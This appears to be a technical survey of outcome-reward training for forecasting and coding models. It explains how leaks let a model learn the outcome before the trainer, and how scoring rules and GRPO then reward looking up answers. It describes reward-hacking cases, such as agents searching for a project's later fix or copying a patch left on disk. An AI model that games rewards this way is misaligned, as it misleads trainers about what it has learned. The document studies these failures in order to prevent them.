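# Training on outcome rewards when the model can know the outcome before the trainer

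## How a model can know an outcome before its trainer does

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the trainer gives the attempt a numerical reward, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including the model's searches and tool calls. For a language model, the reward may come from a person or another model grading the answer. It may also be an *outcome reward*, which is computed from what happened, such as whether the forecast event occurred, whether the repaired program passed its tests, or whether the user kept the edit.

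Outcomes are cheap to collect. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) note that the passage of time provides the label for a forecast, so no annotator has to be paid. Outcomes are also harder to game than a grader's scores. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct answers when training its reasoning model, because it had seen reward hacking (high reward without the intended work) with learned reward models in large training runs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Often the outcome is also what the trainer cares about. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor serves versions of its coding model to real users and turns their responses into reward.

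All of this assumes that the model has to do the work to get the outcome right. If the model has already found out the outcome some other way, it gets the reward whether or not it does the work.

### Two tasks on a timeline

At 20:00 on a Monday, a trainer asks a model for the probability that a company will announce a dividend by 17:00 on Friday. The company announces one at 16:00 on Tuesday, during its quarterly investor call. The trainer's program checks the company's website once, at 20:30 on Friday, records "yes" and computes the reward.

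The other task is to fix a bug. In 2026, a trainer gives the model a software project as it stood on 3 March 2024, along with a user's bug report, and asks for a fix. The project's maintainers published their own fix on 12 March 2024. The trainer rewards the model if its version passes a set of hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' fixed code. The dates are invented, but the method is standard. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes builders of such tasks mining public projects for pairs of a reported issue and its later fix.

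Four terms describe the timing of both tasks. The *settlement time* is when the outcome becomes fixed in the world, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The *label time* is when the trainer records the outcome and can compute the reward. The *cutoff* is the date after which no information may reach the model. The *model's lead* is the time from when the model could know the outcome to the label time.

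| | Dividend question | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Monday, 20:00 | 3 March 2024 |
| Settlement time | Tuesday, 16:00 | 12 March 2024 for the published fix; the moment of submission for the model's own patch |
| Label time | Friday, 20:30 | The trainer holds the fix from the start, and runs the tests minutes after submission |
| Model's lead | Up to 76.5 hours, if the model can search the news | None over the published fix; minutes over the fate of its own patch |

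The dividend question settles at different times depending on the answer. It settles as "yes" as soon as the company makes the announcement, but it can't settle as "no" until Friday's deadline passes. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can turn out true on any day before then but false only in 2030.

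The bug needs two entries because two things are settled at different times. In 2024, the maintainers wrote a patch that passes the tests, which is an answer to the bug. Whether the model's own patch passes is settled only when the model submits it. An agent that has run its patch and seen the program crash may know the outcome a few minutes before the trainer does.

### Open, settled or hidden

Suppose the model answers the dividend question on Monday evening, as the trainer intended. The outcome is still open, so no search can find it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around this case. The system gives a model questions at 20:00, stores the rollouts, fetches the answers at 20:30 the next day and only then fills in the rewards. The paper says this design prevents leakage by construction, which is right as long as every question is still open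 at 20:00.

If the same model answers on Wednesday, the company has already made its announcement, but the trainer's program will not check for it until Friday. The outcome is now a *settled fact* for the model, which can find it with one search. The trainer's record still looks the same as Monday's, with a question, a probability and an empty label field. Han and colleagues note that events and public reporting are not perfectly synchronised, so an event can be over while the source page still shows nothing. A trainer who reads "no label yet" as "has not happened yet" will therefore mix forecasts with lookups. Monday's and Wednesday's versions are both *live episodes*, because the trainer does not know the outcome when the model answers.

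The bug is an example of a *replayed episode*, in which the trainer knows the outcome but intends to hide it from the model, and sets the task at a past date as if nothing later had happened. Much forecasting work also uses replayed episodes. Turtel and colleagues train on events that have already resolved, a method they call Foresight Learning. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent search an archive of dated news but withholds the result until the rollout ends.

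In a replayed episode, the trainer already knows the outcome, but the model still has the same incentive to find it before answering. An outcome reward depends on how well the model's final answer fits the outcome, not on when the trainer learned it, so a model that can look up the outcome first can raise its reward by doing so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Arctic-SWE* while training coding agents on replayed bugs. In a run that lacked one safeguard, searching for the project's later history spread through the rollouts as training went on. Their explanation is that this kind of training reinforces any channel that raises reward until the channel saturates.

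A trainer can ask a live question earlier, before the model can find out the answer. This doesn't work when replaying past questions, because their answers have been public for months or years. The trainer must instead find and block every way the model could get them.

### Who can see the truth, and when

Economists have studied this asymmetry with people in the model's place. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews ways of paying people for honest reports that the buyer cannot check on the spot, and sorts the problem into four classes by who can observe the truth and when:

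- Only the person reporting ever observes it. Participants in a drug trial describe their side effects. Very long-range forecasts belong here as well, since the buyer may not live to see the result.
- The buyer will observe it later. A manager wants an estimate of next quarter's demand today and will have the sales figures when the quarter ends.
- Nobody can observe it any longer, but the person reporting once did, as with an eyewitness to a crime.
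- By the time the buyer observes it, the reward is worthless. An employee asked for the odds that the firm will go bankrupt can collect only if it survives, and so does best to report zero.

The dividend question is like the manager's forecast in that the truth eventually becomes available. In such cases, Lehmann firmly advises paying people by comparing their reports with the truth and not with one another's, because honesty is then the best policy whatever the others do (provided they care only about their expected payment). The same applies to the model's knowledge of its own patch if the hidden tests will expose a fault. If no test covers the fault, the model may be the only one ever to observe it.

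Lehmann's scheme fits training less well at two points. First, its class of short-term forecasts includes both a respondent with a hunch on Monday and one who read the announcement on Tuesday. A buyer of information has little reason to separate them, since either can give a good answer before the figures are in. A trainer has a strong reason to, because the trainer wants the skill that produced the answer and will have the answer itself on Friday anyway. Second, the replayed episode falls outside the four classes. Lehmann reasonably excludes every arrangement in which the buyer already has the information, since nobody pays to be told what they know, but trainers do reward models for answers the trainers already have.

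### Five routes to early knowledge

The model may have learned the outcome in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), because the text can include documents later than the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found these cutoff dates unreliable. They also found that a search tool can return the outcome despite a date filter. When they searched pages from January to September 2024 for the Nobel laureate Nihon Hidankyo, one result highlighted the prize announced in October. The training environment may also contain traces of the outcome. In tasks built from GitHub projects, resetting a project to an old version can leave later versions on the disk, a flaw that the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges. An agent that writes a patch can learn the outcome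 by running it. A model can also infer the outcome from being asked the question at all. If a trainer in 2025 uses only questions that have resolved, and one of them is the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

A *leak* is any route by which information from after the cutoff reaches the model. An agent's view of its own work is not a leak, because agents are supposed to test what they build. Whether memory counts is more disputed. Gui, who studies cheating by coding models, considers it honest work when a model reproduces a fix it saw in training, because the model had that knowledge before the run began. In forecasting, however, the same kind of recall spoils the training episode. Early knowledge is also distinct from reward tampering, in which the model changes the reward process or its inputs,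 though there is time for both when the model knows the outcome long before the trainer does.

### Scoring a probability

A repair passes or fails, so its reward can be 1 or 0. The reward for a probability has to be chosen more carefully. If the trainer rewards the model with the probability it gave to the result that occurred, the model can expect a higher score by exaggerating. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who believes that a six has one chance in six expects a score of 0.72 for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5%.

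A *proper scoring rule* is a score that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The log score, from Good in 1952, is −log p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Both formulas give penalties, and trainers flip the sign to make a reward. A forecaster who said 99% and was wrong gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit, and Turtel and colleagues, who use the log score, keep the model's probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

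A line of algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and it vanishes when p equals q.

For an agent that does its own research, Ye and colleagues split the shortfall from a perfect forecast into two parts. The information gap comes from evidence the agent failed to find, and the reporting gap is the difference between what its evidence supports and what it says. Maximising a proper score minimises the sum of the two. Their proof assumes that the agent learns nothing about the outcome that wasn't available at the forecast date. Without that assumption the score is still proper, but the agent may score best by reporting a fact it has looked up.

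### Comparing rollouts

A reward of −0.09 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, accounts for difficulty by sampling several rollouts on the same task and subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. The result is the rollout's *advantage*. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

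Say four rollouts on the dividend question end in forecasts of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and the company then makes the announcement. The negative Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64, with a mean of −0.225. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives advantages of +0.215, +0.135, +0.065 and −0.415. In the basic version of GRPO, each advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that rollout, so a search query gets the same advantage as the forecast it led to.

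*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues drop that step for forecasting, as do Ye and colleagues, who explain why it does harm. The spread of the rewards depends on which outcome occurred. For the four forecasts above, it is about 0.245 after a "yes" and 0.276 after a "no", so dividing by it gives "yes" more weight. If those forecasts show the model's usual spread, then by Ye and colleagues' formula a model whose evidence supports 50% would drift towards 53%. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged.

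If the bug is too hard for the model and the model can't access the published fix, all four rollouts score 0, every advantage is 0, and the task doesn't change the model. If one rollout finds the fix on the disk and copies it, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Before any division, the copying rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each honest attempt gets −0.25. The update then strengthens the whole copying rollout, including the command that located the fix.

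## What an accuracy reward pays for once the outcome is settled

A model that answers the dividend question on Wednesday can find Tuesday's announcement and report 99% without exaggerating, because that is roughly what it now believes. A proper scoring rule gives it almost the full reward, because the score doesn't depend on how the model formed that belief.

### Why a different proper score does not help

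Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study how strongly such scores reward research. In their model, an expert must state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the expert can flip the coin today as often as it likes at a fixed cost per flip. They prove that under any proper score, one more flip always raises the expert's expected reward, before subtracting the cost. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) has a more general result: a forecaster who makes ideal use of the available information never expects a worse score from having more of it.

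A trainer wants this property because it gives a search agent a reason to read. But the outcome is information too, and knowing it lowers the expected penalty more than any amount of research. Under the Brier score, an expert who never flips the coin says 50% and expects a penalty of 0.25. One flip lowers that to 0.222. Unlimited flips reveal the exact bias but lower the penalty only to 0.167, because a coin of known bias can still land either way. Seeing tomorrow's result would lower it to zero, a reduction three times as large as the 0.083 from unlimited flips.

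Switching to another proper score changes these amounts but can't eliminate the value of seeing the result. Let R(p) be the reward a forecaster expects for reporting their true belief p. Neyman and colleagues show that R is convex for every proper score, so its curve sags below the straight line joining its two ends. A forecaster about to learn the outcome expects pR(1) + (1 − p)R(0), which is the height of that line at p. The value of looking up the answer is therefore the gap between the line and the curve. Closing the gap would require R to be a straight line, but then extra evidence wouldn't raise the expected reward either, and the agent would have no reason to do research. A remedy has to use something other than the forecast and the outcome, such as the date the outcome became public.

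The no-leak assumption in Ye and colleagues' proof has two conditions. What the agent retrieves must contain no more information about the outcome than the dated archive does, which fails if the search tool leaks. The agent's report must also reflect no information about the outcome beyond what it retrieved, which fails if the agent draws on a memory of the outcome from pretraining.

### What looking up the answer is worth

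Suppose a forecaster is calibrated, so that events it puts at 90% happen 90% of the time. Its expected Brier penalty at probability p is then p(1 − p), which is the earlier formula with the report equal to the belief. Its expected log penalty is the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with natural logarithms. A forecaster that knows the outcome can reduce either penalty to zero by reporting it with certainty.

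| Honest forecast | Brier penalty saved | Log penalty saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.056 |

These are averages. With a 90% forecast, looking up the answer reduces the penalty by only 0.01 nine times out of ten, and by 0.81 the tenth time, when the forecast would have been wrong.

Better forecasting usually lowers the penalty by less than knowing the answer does. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their best system, which combines seven forecasts per question, lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues report larger gains, from 0.243 to 0.198 on automatically generated questions and from 0.247 to 0.179 on questions from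 Metaculus. A model could score a similar gain without forecasting any better if it learned to look up the answer to one question in five. If its honest forecasts on those questions would have been 70%, its average Brier score would fall by 0.042, which on a training curve would look much like the 0.045 gained on the generated questions.

The contrast is sharper for search alone. Ye and colleagues took the articles their agent retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The later articles improved the forecasts by 0.011 to 0.016. With the articles held fixed, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Their score sums squared errors over all possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice the Brier score used here. Measured by that Brier score, learning to find better legitimate evidence improved forecasts by less than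 0.01 per question.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leaked pages improve a forecaster's score. The test used 93 yes-or-no questions for which a date-filtered Google search had returned at least one page revealing the answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with an average of 74 clean ones, where lower is better. With about five pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, the score was 0.108. The median penalty with these leaked pages was only 0.014, so a minority of bad misses account for most of the remaining penalty. The figures overstate what a good forecaster would gain from leaks, because without them this model did hardly better than always answering 50%.

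Looking up the answer is even more valuable on open-ended questions, because an honest guess is so often wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, ask the model for a name or a place and the probability q that it is correct. Their version of the Brier score gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A calibrated model that is 20% sure has an expected score of 0.04, while a model that has found the answer scores 1. They also add a point for a correct answer, because training on the Brier term alone led the model to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The extra point encourages honest guesses on hard questions, but for the model that is 20% sure, it also raises the value of finding the answer from 0.96 to 1.76.

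### One group of rollouts

Suppose the model attempts the dividend question four times on Wednesday. In three attempts, it reads older news and answers 60%. In the fourth, it finds the announcement and answers 99%. The negative Brier rewards are −0.16 for each of the first three and −0.0001 for the fourth, with a mean of −0.12. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the three forecasts get advantages of −0.04 each and the lookup gets +0.12.

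A rollout that guessed 99% without looking up the answer would have received the same advantage of +0.12. But if 60% is the calibrated forecast, four in ten such questions end in "no". On those, the guess gets −0.47, while a rollout that looks up the answer forecasts 1% and gets +0.27. On average, the guess gets −0.11 and the lookup gets +0.18. Training with a proper score therefore discourages overconfident guesses, as intended, and continues to reinforce lookups.

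Han and colleagues exclude the search tool's output from the update, so the model isn't trained to recite the announcement. The update still trains it to write the query that found the announcement and the confident answer that followed, and both habits can carry over to the next question.

A leak changes the model most when only some rollouts find it. With the same rewards as above, the sizes of the four advantages add up to 0.24 if one rollout finds the answer, 0.32 if two do and 0.24 if three do. If all four find it, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. The question then no longer trains forecasting, and its reward doesn't push the model back towards honest attempts.

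Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse on easy questions. If only one response looks up the outcome, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, whether the others said 60% or 95%. The lookup raises the reward by 0.16 in the first case and by about 0.002 in the second, but the update reinforces it equally in both.

### Half a leak

Often the model gets only a hint, such as a sidebar headline or a dim memory from pretraining. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out what a hint is worth. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the fraction of the distance from h to y that the leak pulls the forecast. The model then reports

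p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). The Brier penalty is the square of this, so it equals (1 − w)² times the honest penalty. The leak has saved the fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, the leak gives 75% of the penalty reduction that full knowledge would give. In the dividend example, it moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, from 60% to 80%, and cuts the penalty from 0.16 to 0.04. With w = 0.3, the reduction is still 51% of the full amount. A filter that lowers w from 1 to 0.5 therefore removes only a quarter of the leak's benefit.

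The derivation assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth, so it doesn't cover misleading leaks, such as a report about another company with a similar name. It also holds only for the Brier score. Under the log score, the share of the penalty that a leak removes depends on the honest forecast. If the event occurs, a leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth removes 56% of the penalty when the honest forecast was 60%, and 74% when it was 10%.

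Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately adding leaks to training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that the documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Each question had between 0 and 64 such documents. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. They estimated w from how far the probabilities moved, getting 0.24 after one document and 0.42 after 64. By the formula, a w of 0.24 already gives 42% of the full improvement. The formula's predictions fell within the measured confidence intervals for four of five difficulty groups at 16 documents and three of five at 64. The largest miss was on the hardest questions, where the model took in less of the leak than the formula assumed.

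The experiment was about memory and was meant to correct test scores for leakage. But a training reward based on the Brier score would rise by the same amounts, and the gains are largest at the start, where moving the forecast a tenth of the way to the outcome brings 19% of the total improvement. Training can therefore begin to favour the leak when the model has only part of the answer.

### What the model learns

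Chandak and colleagues come closest to a direct test of what training on leaks does to forecasting. They had one language model write questions from news articles and another check them. More than 40% of the questions that the checker selected still contained the answer word for word. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 generated questions without removing leaks, it became worse at forecasting. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks edited out made it better. They suggest that the first model learned shortcuts, though they did not examine what it had learned. The leak was in the question, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a search tool that leaks answers would do.

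A model can also learn to be confident. On a settled question, 99% is the right answer after a successful search. If the model gives the same answer on an open question where its evidence supports only 60%, its expected penalty is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related risk, that rewarding a model for forecasts near 0% or 100% that its research doesn't support removes its incentive to get better at searching and reasoning.

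A leak need not have this effect. A model that can tell when it has found the answer could give 99% then and stay cautious otherwise, and a proper score would reward it for that. But it may not learn to make this distinction if its training questions nearly always have an answer to find. *EchoSpec* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It tested seven search agents trained by reinforcement learning on factual questions that require several pieces of evidence from Wikipedia. Adding eight paraphrases of a false claim to the search results overturned 58–73% of the answers that had been correct, even though the original evidence was still there. The paper attributes this to agents stopping their search too early. It also finds that training on outcome rewards makes agents less willing to abstain when evidence is missing. These agents weren't forecasting, but a forecaster with an open question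 is in a similar position, because it can find plenty of claims but no page that gives the answer.

Overconfidence alone doesn't prove that a model has trained on leaks. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cause it. In their Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. They also showed each question to the model only once, because on a second pass the model would in effect have learned the outcome from its earlier rewards, even if the question had no leak at first.

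### When finding the answer is the job

Someone who asks on Wednesday whether the company will announce a dividend wants to be told if it already has. A developer whose bug has a published fix usually wants the agent to find it. If users want settled facts looked up, it seems odd to keep a model from learning to look them up.

This is a good argument for training models to look things up, but a weak one for letting lookups count toward a forecasting reward. Even people who train models to search distinguish between finding a fact and finding the answer key. *Glasseek* (2026) presents a method for training agents to find obscure information on the web, yet it counts retrieving a benchmark's answers from a copy of the dataset, or reading an earlier agent's solution, as leakage. Finding an answer in these ways doesn't show that the agent could answer a question that isn't in a benchmark.

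The trainer has to decide whether the reward is meant to train lookup, forecasting or both. For lookup, settled facts are plentiful, and the trainer can build tasks from them, check the sources the model cites and give the reward immediately. Forecasting needs questions whose outcomes the model can't find out when it answers, because a question it can look up gives it no practice at forecasting. If the model must do both, a rise in the average reward could come from improvement in either skill, so the trainer would need to mark which questions were settled and score them separately.

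Users will often need a model to both search and forecast in the same answer. If a search on Wednesday finds no announcement, the company may still make one by Friday, so the model has to estimate the probability that it will. A model trained only on questions whose answers it could find has had no practice estimating this.

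## Building forecasting questions from past events

Using questions about past events lets a trainer score each forecast immediately. To make the model forecast something that is already over, the trainer has to recreate what someone could have known at the time, which is the difficult part.

### The procedure

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in six steps that most such projects share:

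1. Choose events that settle after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text is supposed to end.
2. Fix a cutoff for each question and freeze the news archive at that moment.
3. Write the question from the frozen archive alone. Theirs are yes-or-no questions about events that should settle within days or weeks.
4. Filter what the model can read. They supply only articles that publishers dated at or before the cutoff, and they discard articles with a missing or ambiguous date.
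5. Leave the outcome to a separate *resolver*, the person, program or model that determines it for the trainer. Theirs is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads later news but never sees the forecasts.
6. Score the forecasts. The model answers each question four times, the log score turns each answer into a reward, and GRPO compares the four.

The resolver isn't shown the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but the model can't exploit them. Turtel and colleagues also drop questions that the resolver can't answer with high confidence. This may skew the set towards "yes" answers, because often no article reports that an event didn't happen.

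The model was trained on 5,120 questions and tested on 500 more of the same kind, plus 293 that people had written for Metaculus. After training, its Brier score on the Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Averaging out noise can't explain this drop, because the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model still scored 0.239. An untrained Qwen model seven times as large scored 0.211. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

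The method builds on work by Halawi and colleagues, who used outcomes to select good forecasts for a model to imitate, and on the 2025 Polymarket experiments, which turned outcomes into rewards. In all of these, someone other than the model had gathered the evidence before the model saw the question.

### Choosing events and cutoffs

Developers' stated knowledge cutoffs aren't strict enough for the first step. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date instead, because its weights can't contain later news. A developer can still add later facts through the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

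*Future-as-Label* probably fails this test. Its training forecasts run from July 2024 to the end of January 2025, and its test forecasts start in February 2025. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, put the knowledge cutoff of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sibling of Qwen3-32B, at about March 2025. If Qwen3-32B has a similar cutoff, its pretraining text may include many of the training outcomes and some of the test outcomes. Before the forecasting training, the model did barely better than answering 50% every time, which suggests that it recalled little unprompted, but training could still have taught it to use faint memories.

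*AlphaBet* provides cleaner evidence because Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which was released on 28 July 2025, on forecasts dated from 1 August 2025. Its score on later events improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that sums squared errors over all possible answers, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to every answer would have scored 0.771.

A question about an event that settled after the release date can still reveal its answer, as the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday did. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for this reason. They advise keeping a question only if the trainer could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers, which in practice means its deadline must have passed.

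The choice of cutoff can reintroduce a clue to the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) places each cutoff 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by 31 December, and it happens in May. If the count runs back from the day it happened, the cutoff falls between February and May. A model that has learned the 90-day rule could then infer "yes" from a March cutoff and a December deadline. Counting back from the deadline, and dropping questions already settled by the cutoff, would avoid this.

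A cutoff very close to the deadline creates a different problem by making some questions too easy. In a forum reply (Autocast 2022, *Forecasting*), the organisers of an early forecasting competition responded to a complaint that many questions could be answered by looking up historical facts a day or two before closing. They agreed that the time remaining gives away the answers to some yes-or-no questions, but thought it wasn't decisive for most.

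*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,568 Polymarket events with a searchable news archive, and *AlphaBet* trains on part of it. Each event gets between three and ten forecast dates. The number is roughly the square root of the number of available days, so an event with 36 available days gets six. Forecast dates fall at least two days before the question closes, because news from the closing day may already reveal the result and time zone differences make it unclear where the day before ends.

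*AlphaBet* found that training on several forecast dates per event helped. The score was 0.626 with about four dates and 0.668 with one (lower is better). The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. But using several dates rewards the model for the same outcome repeatedly, and Turtel and colleagues had shown each question only once to keep the model from learning outcomes that way. The improvement on later, unseen events shows that the model learned more than the training answers, though the repetition may still have done some harm.

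### Using market prices to select questions

On a prediction market, a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a crowd forecast of 60%. Afifi and colleagues keep a Polymarket question only if its price at the cutoff was between 10 and 90 cents. This removes easy questions and most questions that are already settled. By Wednesday, a contract on the dividend question would trade close to a dollar, so the rule would exclude it.

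The 0.10–0.90 rule uses only what traders knew at the cutoff. *Forecast-Dojo* has a filter with a similar purpose, but it also uses the outcome, dropping events if the market gave the *correct* answer an average probability above roughly 95%. If traders put the favourite at 97% in each of 100 events and their prices are accurate, the favourite should win about 97 times. The filter drops those events but can keep the roughly three upsets. The favourite loses in every event that remains from this group, so a model trained on them could learn to distrust strong evidence. This filter and a related check on price movements removed 188 of 1,965 candidate training events, so the effect on the whole set may be small. Applying the 0.10–0.90 rule at each forecast date would avoid this bias.

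### Questions worded with hindsight

Another problem with writing questions from later news is that reports mostly cover things that happened, often in details nobody would have asked about beforehand. In one published dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. By their own subjective estimate, over 90% of the dataset's questions are ones no one would have asked in advance. Even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy by exploiting these patterns.

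The dataset's builders had tried to balance it by altering questions to reverse their answers, but the altered questions were just as oddly specific. Hindsight also affects which questions are missing. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so a program that writes questions from news articles will rarely ask about its revenue later that year. That would have been an ordinary question in 2024, with an answer of zero.

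Writing questions from a frozen archive avoids both the wording and coverage problems, because the writer doesn't know what happened. Using questions from prediction markets also avoids them, because people wrote those questions while the outcome was still unknown.

### Why a date filter is not enough

Search engine date filters, the obvious way to hide later pages, often return pages that reveal the answer. El Lahib and colleagues tested two such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using each question's opening date as the cutoff. For 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Including pages that gave only strong hints raised the figures to 71% and 81%. These percentages are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched human grades in 76% of the cases checked.

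Many leaks came from pages updated after publication. A search about North Korean missile launches, with a cutoff in November 2021, returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. Another result was an article from 2016 with a sidebar headline about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on a page doesn't always catch these leaks. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

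Sometimes an omission from the search results is a clue to the outcome. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, a search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

Search results leak more for older cutoffs, because pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages retrieved for 2021 cutoffs contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for 2025. Using recent events therefore reduces leaks from search as well as from memory.

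Even if every page is old, today's search engine ranks them, and its ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. Filtering individual pages can't remove this clue. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or ranking models built before the cutoff, but acknowledge that the results may be much worse.

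### Filtering a live search

*Do Your Own Research* lets the model search the live web during training, so the reward can shape how the model gathers evidence. Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model gets up to ten turns and three web searches per question. It can also read pages, old versions of Wikipedia articles, and economic data that stops at the cutoff.

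Retrieved material goes through three layers of filtering. A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites and their known copies. A program then looks for dates, drops results from after the cutoff and deletes lines that contain later facts. Finally, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, screens each result to catch undated pages and indirect clues. Haiku made no errors on a set of labelled examples. Afifi and colleagues also tried four other models, but these threw away too much valid evidence.

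The combined filter can still discard a lot of information. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, given a cutoff of 11 June. Two of its three searches returned nothing. The filter rejected a whole Wikipedia article on the negotiations because it contained the date 18 June, which also removed the article's account of earlier events. The model forecast a 35% chance of a meeting, compared with the market's 11%, and no meeting took place.

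The rejection message leaked a little information because it included the date that caused the rejection. A model could learn from it that an article on the negotiations mentioned 18 June, a week after the cutoff. A message that gave no reason would have been safer.

Discarding pages can also make forecasting too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have suggested the wrong outcome before someone updated it with the right one. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version. If the filter removes the updated page, the model never sees that misleading evidence, and its score is higher than it should be.

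### Searching a frozen archive

*Forecast-Dojo* uses an archive of news articles instead of the live web. Ye and colleagues built it from Common Crawl, a public collection of saved web pages, and it holds 18.8 million articles from March 2025 to May 2026. The search tool removes articles dated after the cutoff, then ranks the rest, and the reading tool checks the date again. The ranking model dates from 2025, so it can't have learned from the events of 2026.

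The saved text never changes, but its date can be wrong. About 59% of the articles carry the publication date given on the page, 28% carry a modification date, and the remaining 13% carry the date on which Common Crawl saved the page. For example, a site may publish an article on 1 September and update it on the 10th, before Common Crawl saves it on the 12th. If the page shows only its publication date, a model making a forecast dated 2 September can read the updated text.

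Ye and colleagues had a model read the 15 most relevant articles for each event, as of two days before closing. They dropped the event if those articles revealed the outcome or contained too little evidence to support a forecast. This check can miss a leak in an article ranked lower. Dating every article by when Common Crawl saved it would be stricter, because the text certainly existed by then, but the model would get some news late.

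Wikipedia offers a similar guarantee on a smaller scale, because it stores every past version of an article with the time of the edit. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models a tool that returned each article's last version before the cutoff. Outcome training with this tool failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he also regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which he thinks weakened these results. The failure is therefore poor evidence against using old Wikipedia versions.

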